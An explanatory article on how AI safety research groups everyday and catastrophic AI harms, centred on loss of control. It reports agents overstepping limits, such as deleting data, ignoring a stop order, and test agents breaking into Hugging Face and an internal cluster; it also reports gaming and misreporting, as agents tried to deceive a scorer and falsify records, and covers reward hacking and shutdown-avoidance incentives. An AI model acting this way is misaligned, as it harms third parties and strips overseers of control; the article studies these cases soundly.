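# Ordinary and extraordinary threats from AI, and why safety researchers treat them together

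## What ordinary and extraordinary threats from AI are

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers study harms that vary widely in severity. Some happen every day, such as a chatbot giving wrong advice, a fraudster using a language model to write convincing messages, or a program deleting files it should have tidied. Others have never happened and would, at worst, end the human species. Part of the AI safety literature treats the whole range as one problem, which is unusual because people who plan for everyday accidents seldom plan for catastrophes too.

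In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported on X that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed, among others, the coding tool Cursor and the Anthropic model running inside it, Claude Opus. Baba Aissa (2026) recounts in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that much of the internet blamed Crane. In 2014 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described a fear at the other end of the range, that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences (machines far more capable than people) that would not act as people wish and would threaten humanity. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) quote the passage in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Horvitz was asking for research into whether such an outcome is possible, not forecasting it.

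A company can rebuild lost records, and other companies can read about the nine-second incident and tighten their own agents' permissions. Human extinction would leave no one to recover or learn from the mistake. Why would anyone design safety measures for both at once?

### Definitions

An ordinary threat is a familiar, limited harm that AI causes now or will soon cause, and that society can recover from. An extraordinary threat is a harm from AI, at the extreme human extinction, that is so large or irreversible that society could not learn from it by trial and error. Grouping the two means treating them as one problem when choosing research and safety measures.

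Both definitions concern what happens to society rather than to the victim. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, doctors, courts and developers can study the death and change what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, uses the word "resilience" for this capacity of societies to absorb shocks, adapt and recover. An extraordinary threat exceeds society's resilience. The date of the harm matters less, so a catastrophe next spring would still be extraordinary.

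Most of these systems are general-purpose: they can write, program and analyse images, whereas a narrow system might only play chess or rank search results. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On its own, a model only produces output such as text. In an AI agent, software connects the model to tools such as an email account, a browser or a company database, so that it can act through a series of steps with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent's mistake, like the deletion at PocketOS, may be complete before anybody has looked, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody believes it.

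Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Being unable to do a task therefore makes a model unreliable but not misaligned.

Ordinary and extraordinary threats can be hard to tell apart in practice. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a case from February 2026, in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete and then wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the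 model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and carried on after Yue told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it. Yue called it misalignment, but a lost instruction also looks much like ordinary unreliability.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Few authors use the terms "ordinary" and "extraordinary" for threats from AI. The more common pairs are "near-term" and "long-term", or "present harms" and "catastrophic risk". Some definitions of AI safety include only one of the two kinds. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the name "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems, a view as old as the phrase "AI safety". The paper argues against any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks.

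The time words cause trouble of their own. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that authors were using one pair of words for four separate contrasts:

- Capabilities: does the issue arise from current AI systems, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the consequences fall on society at once, or far into the future?
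- Certainty: do researchers understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher look at impacts of every scale, or give priority to those that may be especially large?

A single definition could mix two contrasts. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. An issue that current systems cause but that unfolds over fifty years fits neither definition.

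Prunkl and Whittlestone treat all four contrasts as matters of degree and do not assume they are independent. Someone who looks for the largest impacts will usually have to accept more speculation. They suggest that this tension between certainty and extremity may be a central reason why researchers split into camps. On their account, capabilities and impacts describe what people study, and certainty and extremity describe why they chose it.

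Confusing how extreme a threat is with how soon it might arrive has led to arguments that miss the point. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require superhuman AI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem now.

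In these terms, ordinary and extraordinary threats differ mainly in extremity. The distinction also depends on whether society can undo the damage, which the list does not treat separately. The size of a harm does not determine whether it is reversible.

### Three hard cases

Courts in the United States have used software to evaluate criminals. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a complaint by the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford that racial bias in such software led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. The technology is current and quite narrow, but its effects can last for decades, because a long sentence can shape a family's income and a child's prospects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices of this sort could have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. Baum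 thinks they may have limited long-term effect, at least compared with a future transformative AI. Neither paper measures the long-term effect. By the definitions above, the threat is ordinary, however long the harm lasts, as long as a court can notice the bias, withdraw the software and review the sentences.

The reverse combination, an advanced system that does minor damage, has become common. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes one case, in which a year of lecture notes was also lost. In 2020, a program that could take a loosely worded request, open the right files and finish the job alone would have counted as a much more advanced system, and so as a "long-term" matter, yet the damage here was limited to one professor's paperwork. How much harm a capable agent does depends heavily on what its owner lets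 it access, and losing a hospital's records would be far worse than losing a lecture folder.

Of the three, a slow harm with good evidence behind it is the hardest to classify as ordinary or extraordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. It also finds signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, though no effect yet on overall employment. These findings rest on evidence from before December 2025 and are not certain, but they are far firmer than any claim about superintelligence. Each year's loss is small and reversible, since people can relearn a skill and employers can hire beginners again. However, trial and error works only if somebody notices the error, and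 a gradual decline is easy to miss. People may also lose the skills they would need to correct it. The definitions alone cannot classify this harm, because the answer depends on whether small losses add up.

With the two opening examples included, the cases spread out as follows.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS data loss | Current | Immediate | It happened | Small | Ordinary |
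| Biased sentencing software | Current, narrow | Immediate, perhaps lasting decades | Bias reported, lasting effects unknown | Limited | Ordinary while courts can correct it |
| Deleted lecture notes | Advanced by the standards of 2020 | Immediate | It happened | Very small | Ordinary |
| Fading skills and entry-level jobs | Current | Gradual | Early evidence | Small each year, unknown in sum | Ordinary unless the losses add up |
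| Loss of control to superintelligence | Much more advanced | Future, possibly permanent | Speculative | Extreme | Extraordinary |

Only the last row is "long-term" in every column. Recent risk reviews have begun to distinguish between the columns. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses the evidence for each key risk separately from its severity, and finds that both vary from risk to risk.

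### How the division arose, and who tried to bridge it

Worry about extreme outcomes is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good and other pioneers expected human-level machines soon, and Baum traces the later split to the failure of those predictions. During the lean years that followed, known as the AI winter, most researchers turned to narrow systems with practical uses, and many came to believe that talking about human-level AI could damage their reputations.

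Two developments of the 2010s made the dispute public. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, produced systems good enough to raise immediate social questions, and it made the old long-range predictions seem less fanciful. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the extreme scenario to a wide audience, and critics such as Crawford answered that it distracted from discrimination already under way. Baum named the two sides "futurists" and "presentists" and observed that both argue from equality. Opponents of racial bias start from that principle when they fight biased sentencing software. Futurists hold that all lives count equally, including future lives, and since future people may vastly outnumber the living, they conclude that effects on the far future matter most and pass over problems such as biased software.

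The first large attempt at common ground was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its central demand, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", still serves as a plain definition of alignment. The wording was broad enough that people who disagreed about superintelligence could easily sign. More than 8,000 people did, including Bostrom and Elon Musk, who had warned of superintelligence, and Etzioni, who thought such warnings overblown.

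In the paper that accompanied the letter, Russell and colleagues drew up a short-term and a long-term research list, and they sorted the computer science in both under the same four headings. Verification is about whether a system meets its formal requirements, and validity is about whether a system that meets them might still behave badly. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers what people can do once a flawed system is running. Labour markets, liability and privacy appear only in the short-term list, though, and the long-term list contains problems with no short-term counterpart, such as how to verify a system that repeatedly rewrites itself.

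In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnection between the two camps a mistake and argued that each needed the other. They advised people with long-term concerns to watch present-day policy, because research directions and collaborations that form now could shape distant outcomes. They thought people with short-term concerns could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Baum had earlier proposed dividing researchers differently, into those who care about AI's effects on society and those who pursue AI for its intellectual merit.

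By contrast, the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023, the best-known text in the debate, mentions no present harm from AI. Its single sentence says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Only the accompanying material called for attention to both kinds of threat. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and said that people found the most severe ones difficult to raise. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that governments and industry should confront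 extinction risk while also dealing with misuse and misinformation.

By 2026 the big international reviews had largely stopped sorting risks by when they might occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them by how the harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes both scams and biological weapons. Malfunctions include both fabricated answers and loss of control, which the report defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Five months later *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and already a major practical challenge for safety testing. The same agenda covers child safety and users' mental health. Grouping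 these risks is thus established practice, but that is weak evidence that they are one problem.

### What "they belong together" can mean

Arguments for grouping rest on at least one of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One argument for treating ordinary and extraordinary threats together is that they have the same cause. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard AI textbook. Suppose an owner tells a robotic vacuum to collect all the dirt it can, and the machine is able to empty its own container. It will then tip out one load and suck it up again, indefinitely. The fault is in the request, which was for dirt collected when it should have been for a clean floor. Russell and colleagues argue that failures of this type could do correspondingly more harm in more powerful and autonomous systems. If so, people can study small versions of the catastrophic failure in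 machines that only waste electricity when they fail. The argument is weaker to the extent that dangerous systems fail in ways that weak ones cannot. Russell and colleagues suggest one such failure. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, a more capable system could work out that it cannot finish its task once somebody switches it off, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Another claim is that ordinary harms lead to extraordinary ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems may magnify or complicate other existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. The two kinds of harm don't need to share a technical fault. A system that floods a country with false news may work as its operator intends and still leave that country less able to handle a pandemic. Supporting the claim requires a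 causal chain and some idea of how likely each link is. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves the estimates of likelihood to future work.

The third claim is that the same remedy works against both. It is the most practical of the three, and it can hold even where the other two fail. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) makes a political case for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy for different reasons without settling which reasons are right. Baum argues that when an activity helps with both near-term and long-term AI, the two camps have nothing to argue about, since both positions lead to the same prescription. People can support a shared safeguard without believing that a deleted inbox and a lost civilisation are otherwise similar.

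Threats with the same cause may need different remedies. A backup copy kept out of the agent's reach would have let PocketOS recover its data whatever made the agent delete it, but humanity has no equivalent backup. The Singapore agenda lists child safety and loss of control side by side, though their remedies are at different stages. It describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature, and the obstacle is that companies have not standardised and adopted the available tools. For loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, but researchers have not yet invented reliable ones.

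## Loss of control, the mechanism said to link them

Loss of control is the usual candidate for a cause shared by ordinary threats, such as a deleted inbox, and extraordinary ones, such as the end of a civilisation. It means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. Summer Yue's email agent, which kept deleting emails after she told it to stop, is a small example.

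### What counts as losing control

Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the definition above. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the Code with an earlier edition of the international report and found that whether loss of control already happens today depends on the wording used. When a model cheats on a test to get a high score, its user has failed to direct it reliably, so this could count as loss of control under the Code, but not under the international report, because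 the user can easily regain control.

Under the stricter wording, hardly any ordinary threat could involve loss of control, so the proposed link between ordinary and extraordinary threats would fail by definition. Under the wider wording, whether the link holds is an empirical question.

Few authors explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, people need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and they can lose control if any step fails. It also matters whose control is at stake and at what level, since a firm can lose control of one agent and still run its business. On this account, people could lose control of their food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI had gained control of anything. The account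 is so broad that a harvest lost to drought would seem to count too, so it cannot replace a definition about AI systems. But asking whose control failed, and at which step in the loop, helps sort real cases.

A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, and most malfunctions leave people in control. A user who gets a wrong answer can ask again or look it up. The international report therefore lists reliability failures, such as misleading medical advice, separately from loss of control. But the two can coincide. The PocketOS deletion, whatever its cause, took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to correct the agent.

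Stix and colleagues go further by claiming that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. That seems too strong, because people could lose control of a system that is working as designed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper house, adds that somebody might design a system to be hard to control, perhaps to protect it from interference. The library also describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people trust automated decisions too much, or competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

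Misuse differs from loss of control because a person with bad intentions directs the system and can usually stop it. Lack of understanding also differs from loss of control. Developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network arrives at its output, but they can switch it off. According to the House of Lords Library, opacity contributes to loss of control when it prevents meaningful oversight. People can also lose control of a system they understand. An engineer may know exactly how a trading program works and still be too slow to stop its losses.

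### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a spectrum. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and Stix and colleagues wrote the playbook there. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. They rated these on severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the results they derived three degrees:

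- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily and cheaply. OpenAI's agent Operator once made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
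- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion. A United States government review of 2011 had set $1 billion as the loss at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The border with Strict loss of control is existential catastrophe. They priced extinction at $550 trillion and gave it 100 points on a logarithmic scale:

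score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. The $1.4 billion border scores 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The scale compresses large differences, so a failure that causes $1 million in damage scores 41, even though extinction causes 550 million times as much. Eight of the scenarios fall under Bounded loss of control, and the other four, all extinctions, fall under Strict.

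None of these falls under Deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control proper. They accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse events. Under the wider definition, a Deviation can be a real loss of control that happens to do little damage, and the argument for a link depends on such cases.

The graph also has a weakness that matters for judging real incidents. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, severity and persistence, reasoning that longer disasters usually cost more. An agent that causes little damage but is very hard to stop therefore has no proper place on the graph. They list such mismatches among the questions for later research.

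Deviation corresponds to ordinary threats and Strict loss of control to extraordinary ones. Bounded loss of control includes some of each. Society can recover from a $30 billion blackout and redesign the grid, but a large war might destroy the institutions that would have to learn from it. Gruetzemacher adds that the boundary between Bounded and Strict loss of control can move. In some scenarios where regaining control would now be impossible, it could become possible but very costly if, for example, people kept a way to physically shut down power plants that no software could override.

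### How one degree passes into the next

Stix and colleagues name two conditions for a Bounded or Strict event. One is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough capability, resources, access and permission to cause the event. The other is a catalyst that triggers the event, either misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an error unrelated to the system's goals. They give a harmless example of a pure malfunction, in which some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one rare string of characters.

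People can create a state of vulnerability by giving a capable system a critical job and wide permissions, perhaps to keep up with competitors. The system can also create one by getting around its limits and extending its own access.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, because the economic and strategic rewards for giving AI wider access keep growing. They think some catalyst would then eventually appear, and they compare every deployment to a roll of the dice. For example, if each of 1,000 deployments had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

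But they don't estimate these probabilities, and the argument needs more than the fact that all software fails sometimes. A model that explains the wrong word has malfunctioned, but that doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. The risk depends on how often a system with enough access would fail in a way that could cause a catastrophe, and how often that failure would get past every safeguard. That chance can also change, because engineers can learn from earlier failures. The argument is a good reason not to give critical access to systems that nobody can vouch for, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one would happen.

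### Sudden and gradual loss

Apollo's degrees describe how severe a loss of control is, but not how it happens. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control and traces a path to harm for each.

In the sudden form, a single AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes actions that lead to catastrophe. The argument rests on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same things, such as power and resources. Chin notes that people who argue for this scenario rarely spell out the physical steps, and so takes them from a work of fiction, in which an AI makes biological weapons and drones and humanity dies out. The historical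 comparison is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government within a day and ruled for 17 years.

The gradual form involves many systems and no single decisive act. AI becomes good at more and more jobs, employers adopt it widely, and people lose the work that paid for their needs and eventually their say over their own lives. Chin compares this with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, most of which came back within half an hour. "Gradual" describes how the dependence builds up, but the harm that follows may still be abrupt, as it was in the crash, which took minutes after traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms.

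Neither comparison proves much about AI, since people carried out the coup and the market recovered the same day. They are more useful for showing where someone could intervene. In the sudden case, nearly all the chances to intervene come early, while developers can still decide not to build or run the system. In the gradual case, Chin expects little help from developers, because customers want the same capability that displaces workers, and looks instead to how society absorbs the technology.

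Gradual loss of control fits the definition only if a whole society can have control. In the scenario, every employer may be able to switch off its own software at any moment, but no government can reverse the overall dependence. Chin and colleagues allow for this by treating control as relative to a person or group. Apollo's scale does not cover this case, because Stix and colleagues excluded the slow disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain to quantify.

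### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented loss of control so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its own account the same day.

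The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

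The agents' aims have to be inferred from their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without the break-in. But in their reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

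That corrected an earlier reading from 21 July, before the outside investigation, when OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to get test solutions. Both readings describe reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, and the attack could not have raised any scores.

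No person had ordered the attack, and many agents wrote that it was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as permission. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90 per cent took part.

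The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on 13 July, but the agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected. In an update to its first statement, it added that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, with no sign of wider harm there.

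A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had monitors that checked chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

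OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models of this strength use tools in training or testing, and it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details for others to study and providing $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

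The evidence is unusually good for an AI incident, but it has gaps. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The investigators caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their inquiry also covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of the following week comes only from OpenAI.

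### Where the attack falls on the scale

Neither OpenAI nor METR estimates the damage in dollars, but nothing they describe comes near $1.4 billion. By severity, then, the attack was a Deviation and an ordinary threat. Persistence is harder to judge. A Deviation should be simple to stop, and once OpenAI knew what was happening, it began to shut down the test runs, with no reported resistance from the agents. But the agents had operated outside its control for eleven days. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI could still intervene but had lost the ability to sense a reason to do so.

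The attack also fits awkwardly into the other schemes. Chin describes sudden loss of control as involving one superintelligent system, but this attack involved hundreds of agents below that level and took days. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as unplanned coordination among many agents. The Hugging Face agents coordinated without anyone planning it, but they also deliberately worked around barriers people had set. Gruetzemacher wants quick automatic cut-offs for accidents and planned escalation against adversaries, so a mixed case would be hard to handle.

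Such an incident has something in common with the catastrophes people fear, because the agents did things that would help a system trying to escape human control for good. They extended their own access, which is one of the two routes to a state of vulnerability. They pooled their work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. At least 20 per cent showed an interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials.

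In the cases METR examined, though, the false records were meant to fool the scorer, not people. Nothing in the agents' reported reasoning suggests that they sought lasting power or planned to resist shutdown, which is one of the warning signs the Singapore agenda recommends tracking. Normal safeguards might also have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

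The incident arguably involved loss of control, though in pursuit of a petty aim. The damage stayed small partly because agents trying to pass a test had no reason to interfere with a hospital's power supply. That is somewhat reassuring about these agents but less so about future ones, since no safeguard had confined these agents to a harmless aim. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed and added that it might be the last warning shot people get.

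### Threats without loss of control

Many threats of both kinds involve no loss of control. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at nine when they close at eight. The chatbot has only produced a sentence, which the voter can check with the election office, and the developer can correct the model or withdraw it. A literal reading of "reliably direct" would count this as a loss of control because the voter wanted the right time and didn't get it, but it would also count every other error, and the term would then mean no more than unreliability. The case would begin to resemble the passive form that the House of Lords Library describes only if people stopped checking altogether and nobody could reverse the habit.

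Whether fraud involves a loss of control depends on whose control is meant. A criminal who gets a model to write convincing scam messages may be breaking the developer's rules, so the developer has in a sense failed to direct its model. But the model still does what the criminal asks, and stops when the criminal stops. If anyone can download the model, the developer may be unable to intervene at all, though the user still controls it.

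Some extraordinary threats also involve no loss of control over AI. Chin classes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as intentional misuse, separate from both forms of loss of control. In the biological case, an attacker uses an AI design tool to help develop a pathogen, then produces and releases it. The tool stays under the attacker's control and works as intended, though the pathogen may be beyond anyone's control once released. Such an attack could kill so many people that society would not recover. A government could also do irreversible harm by using AI that obeys it to watch its citizens and make its rule permanent.

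Misuse can turn into loss of control. If an attacker releases an agent that breaks into computers and then can't stop it, the harm starts as a deliberate act and continues without a human in charge. So the test has to be applied at each stage of an incident, by checking whether the system is acting against the wishes of the people who are supposed to direct it and whether they can step in before the harm is done.

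| Harm | Kind of threat | Who can direct and stop the system? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives wrong voting information | Ordinary | The developer can correct it, and the voter can check | No |
| Criminal writes scam messages with a model | Ordinary | The criminal | No |
| Email agent keeps deleting | Ordinary | The owner, after running to her computer | Yes, briefly |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Ordinary | OpenAI, once it noticed | Yes, for days |
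| Attacker makes a pandemic pathogen with AI help | Extraordinary | The attacker | No |
| Society can no longer do without AI | Extraordinary if irreversible | Each operator for its own system, nobody for the whole | Yes, at the level of society |
| Superintelligent AI takes over | Extraordinary | Nobody | Yes |

Loss of control therefore connects only some ordinary threats with some extraordinary ones. It covers agents that exceed their instructions, whether they damage one person's inbox or a whole country. If a society can also lose control, it covers dependence on AI that nobody can undo. It does not cover wrong answers that people can still catch, biased software that a court can withdraw, or deliberate harm of any size. Making AI systems perfectly controllable would do little to prevent deliberate harm and might even increase it, because a model that reliably follows instructions is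 also more useful to a fraudster or a terrorist.

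## Do small failures and catastrophic ones have the same technical cause?

To justify grouping small AI failures with catastrophic ones on technical grounds, researchers have to show that the same fault can cause both. Knowing that people lost control of an AI system doesn't explain why it misbehaved. A car with worn brakes and a car with a sleeping driver both fail to stop, but new brakes would help only the first car.

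The usual argument has four steps:

1. Developers cannot directly measure whether an AI system does what people want, so in training they reward something measurable that stands in for it.
2. Many of today's failures come from the gap between the stand-in and what people want.
3. The gap persists as systems become more capable, while the damage it can do grows.
4. So studying and fixing small failures helps to prevent large ones.

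Hardly anyone disputes the claim about training. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The person designing the grader can check whether software passes particular tests more easily than whether it works. Critics dispute the rest of the argument. Some doubt that the gap between passing tests and working could ever lead to a catastrophe, while others expect that it will but doubt that studying today's failures will show researchers how to prevent it.

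### The robot and the bleach

Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They left superintelligence aside because they thought discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. Most of their examples concern an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

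In one of them, the designer notices that the more the robot cleans, the more bleach it uses. Bleach use is easier to measure than cleanliness, so the designer rewards the robot for using bleach. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot uses one litre on a day of light cleaning and two on a day of thorough cleaning. Training will reinforce thorough cleaning, and the office will get cleaner. But mopping is a slow way to use up bleach. If the robot ever tips ten litres down the drain, it earns five times the reward of its best day's cleaning. Training then reinforces dumping bleach, and the robot stops cleaning the office even though its reward is higher than ever.

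Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure stops being one when people turn it into a target. The amount of bleach used was an accurate measure of cleaning as long as the robot used bleach only to clean. A clumsy robot might never discover that it can pour bleach down the drain. A more capable one tries more strategies, and Amodei and colleagues argue that the chance of a workable cheat rises steeply with the number of strategies available. This is the main theoretical reason to expect the gap to persist.

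Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives have general causes, which will affect careful designers too. A robot that sees only part of the office might be rewarded for seeing no mess, and it can earn that reward by closing its eyes. The reward also depends on physical parts, such as sensors, which a system with enough freedom to act could tamper with. If a person hands out the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This last case is much closer to the catastrophes people fear, but the explanation is still a bad objective.

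"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is cautious about linking small failures to catastrophic ones. Developers could usually spot problems in the simple systems of that time during testing and correct them, and a badly designed advertising system would lose its owner some revenue before it was replaced. The paper calls the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

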